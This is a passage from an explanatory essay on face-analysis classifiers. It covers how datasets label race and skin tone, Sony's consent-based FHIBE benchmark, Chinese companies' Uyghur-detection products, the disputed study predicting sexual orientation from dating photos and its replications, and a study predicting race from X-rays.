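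None of these scales removes the effect of lighting, which can make the same person look darker in one picture than in another. The evenly lit portraits in *Gender Shades* largely avoided this problem. Kärkkäinen and Joo also object that skin colour cannot stand in for race. In their data, the typology angle did not separate East Asian from White faces at all. They mention Nikon cameras that displayed a message asking Asian users whether someone had blinked. The shape of the eyes probably caused this fault, so an audit by skin tone could easily miss it.

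The choice of label depends on the suspected fault. Skin tone is the better label if a camera may be underexposing dark faces, but it is of little help in finding faults related to face shape. However, Hanna and colleagues warn that measuring facial proportions comes close to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face, which people once used to justify racism.

### Asking the people in the pictures

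Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025, labels people by what they say about themselves. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, by Hutiri and Hoag (2025), it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from around the world. These people reported their age, pronouns, nationality and ancestry, and described their hair and eyes. They gave both their natural skin tone and how it looked in the picture, which helps to separate skin tone from the effect of lighting. Other people outlined the faces and bodies.

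FHIBE records ancestry rather than race. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025), participants had to choose at least one large region, such as Africa or Asia, and could choose several. They could also name a part of the region, such as Western Africa. Marisol, the Dominican New Yorker, could select both Africa and Europe, which FairFace's labels do not allow. But an Egyptian and a Nigerian can both answer "Africa", even though strangers may treat them very differently.

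The greater difference from FairFace is consent. FairFace used pictures under Creative Commons licences, which give the photographer's permission but not the subject's. Everyone identifiable in FHIBE signed a form agreeing to the publication and use of their images and personal information, after Sony had told them about the risks, including deepfakes. Sony required its contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw later and keep their pay. Sony then publishes a new version without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one. Participants were told that Sony cannot undo research or software that others have already produced with the data.

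Collecting FHIBE's pictures cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is roughly $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 Sony staff, which helps explain why FHIBE has fewer than a tenth as many pictures as FairFace. Sony aimed for an even spread over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, which would mean about 40 people in each. If software fails for 5% of the people in a group of 40, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, so FHIBE can reveal only large gaps between groups this small. The groups are in fact uneven, with too few older people and people with lighter skin. Participants also had to know some English, and residents of mainland China and four American states, including California and Texas, could not take part.

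Sony allows developers to use FHIBE to test, for instance, whether software works equally well for different groups when it detects faces or recognises the same person in two pictures. The terms of use forbid using the pictures to infer anyone's race or gender, or to evaluate software that sorts people into such categories. An auditor therefore could not use FHIBE to repeat *Gender Shades*, even though the participants' own answers would make better labels than the annotators' judgements used in that study.

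## Software that flags Uyghur faces

Sony forbids users of its benchmark from inferring anyone's race. Chinese police forces have asked their suppliers for software that infers race, mainly to find Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic people from Xinjiang in north-western China. Rights groups say the government has held as many as a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps there, which it calls vocational training centres (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020). China denies mistreating them.

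In April 2019 the New York Times reported that police were also using face software to pick out Uyghurs in cities far from Xinjiang. One city in central China had run 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs, according to a summary of the investigation by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). That figure counts scans, so a person who passed a camera every day could be counted thirty times. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such software since 2018, according to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019). Police in Shaanxi, for example, wanted cameras that could sort faces into "Uyghur/non-Uyghur".

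### From police standards to products

Much of the documentary evidence comes from IPVM, an American company that researches the surveillance industry. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, IPVM's government director, Healy (2021), traces the demand for this software to official standards. In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security that listed "ethnicity recognition" with two values, Uyghur and non-Uyghur. The ministry never published the draft, but a similar standard from the same year included ethnicity and skin colour without naming any group. Tenders for camera networks in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu did name Uyghurs. The companies' own documents give some idea of whether officials could buy what these standards and tenders described.

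The best known of these is a confidential test report dated 8 January 2018, which Huawei had left on its public website. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes how the two companies ran Megvii's facial recognition software on Huawei's equipment. "Uyghur alert" was one of dozens of basic functions that passed. But the test was of whether the two companies' products worked together, so a pass may mean only that the alert reached Huawei's system, not that the people it flagged were Uyghurs. The report mentions no customer.

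Huawei replied that the report was "simply a test" and had not been used in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, and China's foreign ministry called IPVM's account slander. Huawei later added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. This is hard to reconcile with a patent application that Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed in July 2018. Healy says the application described a system that classified passers-by as Uyghur or Han, China's majority group. The application casts more doubt on Huawei's claim that it did not develop such systems than on its claim that it did not sell them, since companies do patent things they never sell.

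Alibaba's Cloud Shield service screens online pictures and videos for customers. A guide to the service listed whether a face was Uyghur among the attributes it could detect. If a customer switched this feature on, it would have flagged even a video of a Uyghur woman describing her first day at university, as IPVM pointed out in Radio Free Asia's *Alibaba Cloud Services Offered Racial Profiling of Uyghurs to Commercial Clients*. Alibaba said it was "dismayed" to learn of the feature, that no customer had deployed it, and that it had removed ethnic tags from its products. IPVM objected that Alibaba gave no evidence it had only been testing the feature.

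Kingsoft, another cloud company, had a similar guide, with an example in which the software gave a confidence of 48.7% that a face was Uyghur. Kingsoft withdrew the product and said in its defence that the software had never been able to identify Uyghurs.

In November 2020, an engineer found a label for Uyghurs in code published by Dahua, a large camera manufacturer. The company said it sold no products with ethnicity-focused recognition. Three months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) described documents for Dahua's police platform that listed a "real-time warning for Uighurs" as a feature. The newspaper could not establish whether anyone had used it, and Dahua did not answer its questions. According to Biometric Update, a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" had passed an internal test in March 2019. A face does not show where someone lives, so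 this warning presumably also required the system to identify the person.

Hikvision, the largest camera manufacturer, advertised a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy. It deleted the web page in 2019 after IPVM asked about it. Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had phased out minority recognition, but IPVM then found a $6 million government contract that specified Uyghur recognition from Hikvision.

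### The photographs from Dalian

Academics were publishing research on the same task. In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of the face that best distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans (a recognised minority in China). They used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students, 100 from each group, at Dalian Minzu University. The students were aged 18 to 22 and posed in good light.

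A program marked points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and measured the lengths of the lines between them. A second program chose the lengths that were most closely related to the ethnic label and overlapped least with one another. The researchers used these to draw three T-shaped regions. The best region, which covered the eyes, nose and mouth, gave an accuracy of 78%, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*.

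Guessing among three equal groups would give 33%, so the measurements carried some information about ethnicity. But the dataset included no Han students. A program that can tell Uyghurs from Tibetans and Koreans may be useless for finding Uyghurs in a mostly Han crowd, which is what the police wanted. Coda Story mentioned a 2016 conference paper that was closer to that task, on telling Uyghur faces from Han ones. It found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had applied the Dalian results, although the researchers mentioned border control and public security as uses for face recognition.

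The study attracted little notice until May 2019, when Os Keyes, who had surveyed the research on gender classifiers, posted its abstract on Twitter. Wiley, the publisher, defended it by saying that facial recognition research benefits from "expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". That is a good reason to test whether facial recognition works for Uyghurs, but the study was about classifying them. Wang and colleagues had even found that the study's T-shaped regions were unsuitable for ordinary face recognition.

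The official objections were mostly about consent. One of the researchers, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia, which concluded in 2021 that Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approval. The consent form given to students stated that the research was non-commercial but omitted its purpose, which was to identify ethnic groups. The approval letter from Dalian Minzu University was dated two months after the researchers submitted the paper. Liu resigned during the investigation and moved to a Chinese university.

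Curtin asked Wiley to retract the study. Wiley instead removed Curtin's name from it, in a note also titled *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), which accepted that the Dalian university had approved the study. Wiley had already issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, which it extended in *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024). The researchers had said they collected the faces in 2014, but pictures apparently from the same set had appeared in work from 2010 and 2012. Wiley had not retracted the study as of that correction, in March 2024. The engineering association IEEE retracted another study that used the same faces, because the database no longer existed and the researchers did not answer questions about consent.

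Consent is a narrow basis for judging such research. Better consent forms would have protected the 300 students, but a working classifier would mostly affect Uyghurs who were not in the study. Yves Moreau, a Belgian engineering professor who campaigned for the retraction, asked whether anyone needs models that track such vulnerable groups. James Leibold, who studies ethnicity in China, told Coda Story that the work could harm minorities because pre-emptive racial profiling was already widespread.

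### A category printed on a card

Race categories vary between face datasets, but the Chinese state records an official ethnicity for every citizen on their identity card. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes Vera Zhou, a student who could pass as Han. In 2019 she scanned her card at a shopping mall in Xinjiang and looked into the camera, and an alarm went off. The card gave her ethnicity as Hui, another Muslim minority. As a precaution, she usually pretended that she had left the card at home, but this time she forgot.

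Police can read a person's ethnicity from their identity card, so a Uyghur alarm is for people who have not shown one. What the alarm measures depends on where the companies got their labels. If they trained it on photographs from the identity register, it estimates how likely a person with a given face is to have "Uyghur" on their card. It would make mistakes even with flawless pictures. Suppose two brothers who look alike have a Han father and a Uyghur mother, and their parents registered one as Han and the other as Uyghur. The software will probably give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

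If annotators supplied the labels, the alarm detects whether a person would look Uyghur to them. Hikvision once advertised jobs labelling images at an armed police camp in Xinjiang's capital, and applicants had to be Han. Healy notes that the purpose of this work is unclear, and Hikvision denied that the institute named in the advertisements existed. If those workers did label ethnicity, the labels treated as correct recorded which faces looked Uyghur to Han employees.

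The software's output does not measure a person's religion, language or sense of who they are. That matters less here than it did for gender classifiers, because the police want to know whom the state counts as Uyghur. An official with access to the state's register could compare the software's alarms with it and calculate a meaningful error rate.

### How many people an alarm would flag

Even if that error rate is low, most of the alarms could be false. In a hypothetical city of one million people, 1,000 of them Uyghurs, cameras scan each resident once. If the software is equally accurate for Uyghurs and everyone else, the results are as follows.

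| Accuracy | Uyghurs flagged | Other people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

If the software had the 90% accuracy Hikvision advertised, police who responded to every alarm would stop 112 people for each Uyghur they found. False alarms would probably affect the same people repeatedly, since Khan and Fu found that race classifiers persistently disagree about particular faces. For example, someone from another Central Asian minority might set off the alarm every day on the way to work.

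The main problem with these alarms is the harm they do when they work. An officer can clear up a false alarm by checking an identity card, though the stop may be unpleasant, but a person flagged correctly faces whatever the police do to Uyghurs. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told IPVM that the practice targets one group with automated technology "for the purpose of persecution", an objection that applies however accurate the software is.

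A perfect alarm would arguably be worse than a faulty one. In the hypothetical city, it would find the 100 Uyghurs whom the 90% accurate version missed. It would also save the police 99,900 mistaken stops, making it practical to track a small minority in cities where false alarms would otherwise overwhelm officers. The people spared those stops would be better off, but that benefit would outweigh the harm only if a large number of identity checks were worse than tracking or detaining another 100 Uyghurs and extending the system to more cities.

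The Chinese authorities would deny that the purpose is persecution. The foreign ministry told CNBC that facial recognition helps to prevent crime and does not target any ethnic group, and state media have defended surveillance in Xinjiang as necessary against terrorism. The security defence is weak because ethnicity is a poor proxy for danger. Suppose that one Uyghur in 10,000 were planning an attack. An alarm that identified Uyghurs perfectly would flag all 1,000 in the city, and there would be about a 90% chance that none of them was planning an attack. One of the Dahua guides listed "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" as a category to track, and no improvement in face analysis would make that category valid.

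The validity problem therefore lies mostly in the step from ethnicity to suspicion. In Jacobs and Wallach's scheme, the persecution itself would also count as a failure of consequential validity. The more accurately the software identifies Uyghurs, the worse things are for them. The European Union's ban on inferring race from faces has no exception for accurate software.

Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown University's law school, went further, saying ethnic-classification tools have "no positive application", according to ID Tech Wire. Her claim is too broad for classifiers in general, since auditors can use estimated race to check other software for bias. But it is much harder to think of a good use for software that alerts police when it classifies a passer-by as Uyghur.

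### Sanctions

In October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American products (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). They included Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, another facial recognition company. The stated reason was the repression of minorities in general.

In December 2021, the U.S. Treasury Department (2021) said that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed programs to determine ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, and had highlighted in patent applications that it could identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. Treasury barred Americans from trading SenseTime's shares but did not freeze its assets. The ban briefly delayed SenseTime's Hong Kong stock market listing, according to JD Supra's *End-of-Year Sanctions Target Chinese Supply Chains and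 AI, Quantum Computing, and Biotechnology*. In its *Company Statement* (2021), SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said it had been caught up in geopolitical tension.

An undated dossier by SpyLedger lists the restriction on SenseTime as still in effect. It is uncertain whether Chinese police still relied on Uyghur alarms in 2025 and 2026. The company documents described above date mostly from 2018 to 2020, and several companies deleted theirs when journalists or researchers asked about them.

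## Predicting sexual orientation from dating photographs

Identity cards do not record sexual orientation, and many people have good reason to keep it private. In September 2017 newspapers reported that software could work it out from a face. They were reporting on *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. In its best-known result, the software was given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, and correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. Two American LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the work "junk science".

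Most researchers who criticised the study accepted that the software did better than chance. They doubted that it was detecting anything about faces rather than how people groom and photograph themselves, and that it would be much use outside the study.

### How the study worked

Wang and Kosinski collected photographs from public profiles on an American dating site. After filtering, they had 35,326 pictures of nearly 15,000 white men and women, half of them gay. They labelled users as gay or straight based on the gender the users had stated for themselves and for the partners they wanted. The study left out bisexual people.

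Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, to convert each face into 4,096 numbers. They condensed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that a gender classifier uses for scoring, to estimate each person's probability of being gay. To test the regression on people it had not been fitted to, they divided the sample into 20 parts and made predictions for each part using a regression fitted to the other 19.

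With one photograph per person, the software scored 81% for men and 71% for women. With five, it scored 91% and 83%. Mechanical Turk workers judging the same kind of pictures scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

The dating-site labels are better than those in most face datasets, because people seeking a partner have little reason to misstate whom they want. But Sandelson (2018) points out that Wang and Kosinski never define sexual orientation and treat it as fixed. Who counts as gay depends heavily on the definition. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell) reports a survey of 8,000 Americans in which about 6% called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, but 10% of the men and 20% of the women reported some sexual or romantic attraction to their own sex. The dating-site label records only what a person was openly looking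 for, so it misses attraction that someone does not act on or admit to.

### What 81% means

The 81% is an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen gay man from the sample a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing would get 50%. This comparison is easier than identifying gay men in a crowd, because exactly one man in each pair is known to be gay.

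To label individuals, someone has to choose a cut-off score, and the result then depends on the base rate. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the formula. If p is the share of people who are gay, α the share of gay people the test gets right and β the share of straight people it gets right, then the share of flagged people who are gay is

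pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

Suppose that 7% of men are gay and that a test is right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men. Then

0.07 × 0.81 / (0.07 × 0.81 + 0.93 × 0.19) = 0.24

so about three in four of the men it flags are straight. Even this flatters the software, because an AUC of 81% does not mean that it gets 81% of each group right. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the cut-off that treats the groups equally is right about only 73% of each, and 17% of the flagged men are gay.

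Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, a reply to their critics that they last updated in 2022, accept that calling every man straight would be right 93% of the time. They answer that a persecutor would not need to classify everyone, and could go after only the highest scores. They give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. The last column below is a calculation for one photograph, again assuming bell curves. (The same assumption reproduces their own figures to within three men.)

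| Men selected | Gay men expected from a random draw | Gay men among the highest scores, five photographs | Gay men among the highest scores, one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 47 | about 30 |
| 30 | 2 | 23 | about 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | about 6 |

Gelman and colleagues write that nothing in the study suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. That is true if the cut-off score is low enough to catch most gay men, but not if it is very strict. If the software worked as well on the public as on the dating site, which is a large assumption, most men on a short list of the highest scores would be gay, but the list would leave out most gay men.

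### The appeal to hormones

Wang and Kosinski also offered prenatal hormone theory as an explanation. It holds that gay men were exposed to less androgen (male hormone) than usual before birth, and lesbians to more. Androgens also shape the face, so on this theory gay men should have slightly feminine faces and lesbians slightly masculine ones. In composite pictures, the men whom the software rated most likely to be gay had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than those it rated least likely. The women differed in the opposite direction. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women, and Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming can hardly change an outline.

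The study's own results count against this theory. When Wang and Kosinski tried to detect gay people using only a model of how male or female a face looked, they got 57% for men and 58% for women. If facial femininity and masculinity were the main signal, that model should have done much better.

Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on misleading statistics, adds that the composites exaggerate any difference because they average only the 100 faces at each extreme. It also lists other possible causes of a real difference in face shape, including genes, diet and exercise. Finding no difference would not have counted much against the theory either, since its supporters could have said that the hormones act mainly on behaviour.

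Wang and Kosinski have relied on the theory to varying degrees. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes them as finding "strong support" for it. In the later note, they say that their results do not prove the theory, and that agreement with it makes their results more credible. But the theory can't support the classifier if the classifier is also part of the evidence for the theory.

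### Glasses, make-up and lighting

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked at Google, and Todorov is a psychologist who studies first impressions of faces. They noticed that the composites differed in more than bone structure. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not, and the average gay man had glasses. They used a survey of 77 yes-or-no questions to test whether such differences were real. Straight women wore more make-up than lesbians. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and more often liked how they looked in glasses. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men.

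Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men's fainter beards might come from low androgen exposure. The survey counts against that, because men in their forties had about as much facial hair whichever sex they were attracted to. The effects of hormones before birth should not wear off at 40, whereas fashions differ between generations. Wang and Kosinski also linked straight men's darker faces to testosterone, but straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors.

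Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to match the software without photographs. For pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the woman who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither do. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, compared with 71% for the software. Guessing that the taller woman is the lesbian was right 51% of the time.

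This shows that presentation carries enough information to explain the result for women, but not that the software used it. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the software had been more accurate. Its proposed explanation for the differences in face shape is camera angle. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and straight men may hold the camera lower than gay men do.

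### Two replications

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested several of these suggestions in *A Replication Study* (2019), using 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Dawei Wang's doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), used about 31,800 pictures of white Americans on one dating site. Both studies followed the original method closely. The table gives AUCs as percentages.

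| Study | Men | Women | Men, several photographs | Women, several photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 81 | 71 | 91 (five) | 83 (five) |
| Leuner | 68 | 77 | 78 (three) | 88 (three) |
| Dawei Wang | 66 | 70 | 80 (five) | 73 (five) |

The first two columns are for one photograph, except that Dawei Wang's figures average the results for all of each person's pictures, typically about two. Both replications confirm that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but their results for men are well below the 81% that made the news.

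Leuner's results partly support the critics' points about camera angle, beards and glasses, but no single habit on the critics' list explains the result. Head tilt was only weakly correlated with sexual orientation, at 0.16 or less in every direction, though Leuner, like Wang and Kosinski, had already discarded pictures taken from steep angles. When Leuner balanced the sample so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, the AUC for men fell only from 68% to 67%. Balancing for glasses had the same small effect.

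Leuner also ran the software on three pairs of photographs in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had posed as stereotypically gay and stereotypically straight. The software gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner concludes that it is "invariant" to such changes, but three people are too few to support that.

In a more informative test, Leuner blurred each picture into a grid of 25 coloured squares, in which no jaw or nose is visible. A classifier trained on these still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, only five points below the full method. It did about as well as a classifier that used the measured positions of 83 points on the face. So much of the signal may lie in colour and brightness.

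Leuner's data have a serious flaw, however. All the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, but about nine in ten of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. If the sites processed pictures differently, a classifier could learn to tell the sites apart. Leuner mentions this possibility but couldn't rule it out.

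Dawei Wang's data avoid the problem because they came from a single site. In one experiment, Wang covered the middle of each picture with larger and larger blank rectangles. When the rectangle covered 96.7% of the picture, leaving a border less than two pixels wide, the software still did better than chance. How much better is unclear, because the effect size Wang reports for men would ordinarily imply an AUC of about 78% from the border alone, which can't be right when the whole picture gave 66%.

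Another experiment replicated Wang and Kosinski's finding that gay men's faces were brighter than straight men's in the photographs, but the backgrounds were brighter too, by a similar amount. Testosterone may darken skin, but it cannot explain the difference in backgrounds. The published version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), adds that a picture's average red, green and blue values were enough to predict sexual orientation better than chance.

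These results don't rule out a contribution from face shape. The full pictures gave better predictions than the borders or the coloured squares, and some of the difference could come from bone structure. But the replications show that self-presentation contributes, and no comparable experiment has isolated the effect of bone structure. *Calling Bullshit* favours three-dimensional measurements of faces, because a photograph mixes the shape of a face with how the picture was taken.

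*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used image-generating AI models to alter faces to look "gay" or "straight". The two versions were easy to tell apart, with a separability of 0.85, compared with 0.52 for a control. This result measures the models' stereotypes, so it is not a replication on real people.

### Who posts on a dating site

Everyone in the original sample had publicly said which sex they wanted to meet. Gelman and colleagues stress that the gay users called themselves gay and also wanted others to know. "Gaydar", the supposed ability to spot gay people, began as a way for members of a hidden minority to signal to one another. A dating profile is an especially strong signal because its purpose is to attract the right people.

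Kosinski and Wang call this a serious limitation and give several replies. Their software also worked on Facebook pictures. Human judges did no better with the dating photographs than other judges had with standardised laboratory pictures, so the dating photographs were not unusually revealing, at least to people. VGG-Face had learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, so temporary details such as lighting and expression should not affect its output.

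The Facebook test does not answer the objection, because it too used openly gay men who had chosen their own pictures. The roughly 900 men had said they were looking for a male partner and had "liked" pages such as "I love being gay". Tom White, a New Zealand researcher, found that the output of VGG-Face could be used to distinguish a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time, and to identify faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 pictures. A network can therefore record expression and pose even if it recognises people despite changes in them.

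The reply about human judges is stronger, but the evidence for it is disputed. *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences* counts roughly 22 articles in which people guessed sexual orientation from faces better than chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance once researchers controlled for lighting, pose, glasses and make-up. In one study, people identified gay men from Facebook pictures with 58% accuracy, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

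Wang and Kosinski also inferred from the human scores that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Calling Bullshit objects that the contest was unfair. The software had studied thousands of labelled examples and the workers none. People can see a baseball cap or a pair of glasses perfectly well, but they are bad at working out how much each should change their guess. A computer that beats untrained people at blackjack has not seen through the backs of the cards. (For race in X-rays, the case for a signal that people cannot see is much stronger.)

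The original data are also disputed. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on Gelman's blog, describes an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski made public. The anonymous researchers reported that every AUC was below 57% after they shuffled the order of the records and repeated the selection of users. They also could not reproduce the published number of gay men. Gelman had not checked these findings. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the files to protect people's identities, which should not have made so large a difference, but a mistake in the reanalysis could have. For example, if the shuffling separated people from their own face data, the AUC would fall to near 50%. The two replications used other photographs, so this dispute does not affect their results.

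### Political views and standardised photographs

Kosinski later predicted political orientation in the same way. In a 2021 study using Facebook and dating photographs, his model picked the more conservative of two people more than 70% of the time. The objections about self-presentation apply here too, since age, sex and ethnicity, which are often visible in a photograph, are also related to how people vote.

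Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) dealt with many of these objections by photographing 591 people in a laboratory. The participants removed make-up and jewellery, tied back their hair and kept a neutral expression. After controlling for age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated with participants' answers to a political questionnaire at r = 0.22. Human judges did almost as well, at r = 0.21.

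A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Predictions with this correlation would identify the more conservative of two random participants about 57% of the time. The comparison with the earlier 70% is rough, because the laboratory sample was far smaller and the method different, but it suggests that much of the signal in ordinary photographs, though not all, comes from things a laboratory can remove. Neither of the replications on sexual orientation used laboratory photographs like these, which would be the obvious next test.

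Even if a standardised photograph contained a signal of politics or sexuality, that would not show that either is innate. Kosinski and Wang themselves describe several ways a trait and a face can become linked. Character can alter a face over the years, other people's reactions to a face can alter character, and hormones, genes or upbringing can affect both.

### Physiognomy and the criminal face

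Many critics see this research as a revival of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces. Physiognomy goes back to the ancient world, and its practitioners have often borrowed from the science of their day. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace it through the anthropology and psychology of the 19th century and the genetics and statistics of the 20th. They compare the hormone explanation to "sexual inversion", a discredited Victorian theory that gay men were in some sense women and lesbians men. Santo also considers software that guesses whether someone is queer a return to physiognomy.

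Measuring bodies to sort people has also had legal consequences. According to Leuner, researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa measured 133 "coloured" men in 1937, and this work helped establish "coloured" people as a separate racial group under apartheid.

Kosinski and Wang agree that physiognomy rested on superstition and racism, but say that a discredited field can still have been right about something. That is fair, because the field's history doesn't refute a measured AUC. They also argue that because people guess some traits from faces slightly better than chance, modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that the face to some extent displays character. This overstates the evidence. Physiognomists claimed that the face reveals a person's inner nature, but someone who infers from a stranger's eyeshadow that she is probably straight is relying on a custom about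 makeup.

The same confusion is easier to see in a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who reported that software could tell criminals from other men with 89.5% accuracy. They used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Although identity photographs are more uniform than dating pictures, the criminals' pictures came from the police and the others from the internet. Critics noticed that in the published examples the men without convictions wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly, while the criminals did neither. The software could have scored well by detecting shirts and expressions.

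Conviction is also a flawed label, because it reflects what police and courts did as well as what the convicted person did. If judges or witnesses are more likely to believe that men with certain faces are guilty, software trained on convictions will associate those faces with crime, even if these men commit no more crime than anyone else. Wang and Kosinski's labels do not have this defect, because the users supplied them.

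### Publication as a warning

Kosinski and Wang say they found their results disturbing and thought hard about whether to publish them. They published them because they believed that companies and governments already had the photographs and the methods, and that gay people did not know about the danger. At least eight countries punished homosexual acts with death at the time, according to Leuner. The researchers used only standard tools and argue that they therefore gave persecutors no new advantage.

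They add that the dispute about causes hardly affects the danger. If grooming reveals people's sexual orientation, those people still lose privacy, and many grooming habits are unconscious or hard to change. Dawei Wang's experiments support this point, since neither masking the face nor blurring the picture removed the signal.

This is the best argument for the study, but the reason the software works determines which photographs are dangerous. A man on a dating site who says he wants to meet men has already disclosed what the software predicts. The people with most to lose are those who hide their sexual orientation, and the pictures a hostile government holds of them are mostly passport photographs and camera footage. The software may work badly on those pictures if it relies on how openly gay people present themselves to possible partners, but it may work nearly as well on them as on dating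 photographs if it relies on the shape of the jaw. The study did not test this, so it could not show how great the danger is to the people it was meant to warn.

Todorov has objected that merely discussing such software might encourage repressive governments to try it. That risk exists even if the software is inaccurate. In Kosinski and Wang's own example, police who investigated the 100 men with the highest scores would find 47 gay men and wrongly suspect 53 straight men. If the software did no better than chance, they would find seven gay men and wrongly suspect 93 others. The well-publicised figure of 91%, which the researchers compare with the accuracy of mammograms, makes using the software this way more tempting. Doctors follow up a suspicious mammogram with further tests, but police have no test that could confirm a man's sexual orientation.

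Kosinski and Wang cite Kosinski's 2013 study as a precedent in their favour. It showed that Facebook "likes" reveal intimate traits, and they say that Facebook stopped making likes public by default within weeks. One company could remove most of that exposure by changing a setting, but a face is much harder to hide. Kosinski and Wang conclude that the safety of gay people will depend more on tolerance than on privacy. Dawei Wang puts more of the burden on companies and governments. Dating sites could start by showing photographs only to logged-in members, since both the original study and Dawei Wang's collected photographs from public profiles.

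## Race predicted from medical X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that standard neural networks can do it almost perfectly. This result is the hardest case for the claim that race cannot be read from images. The patients reported their own race, so the software was not copying annotators' impressions. X-rays also mostly lack the make-up, beards, hairstyles and posing that complicate studies of dating photographs.

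### How well the software did

The team had posted a first version of the paper as *Reading Race* (2021). They used three large collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, and smaller collections of other scans. They defined race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see people with how people identify themselves. They trained networks on part of a collection and tested them on the rest, and also on scans from elsewhere where they could.

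| Scan | Patients | AUC, same collection | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 208,991 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 1,326 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 | – |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray figures are for picking out Black patients. For Asian patients the AUC fell as low as 0.91 at a new hospital. The other tests only separated Black from white patients. (For hands, the study gives 0.91 in a second table.)

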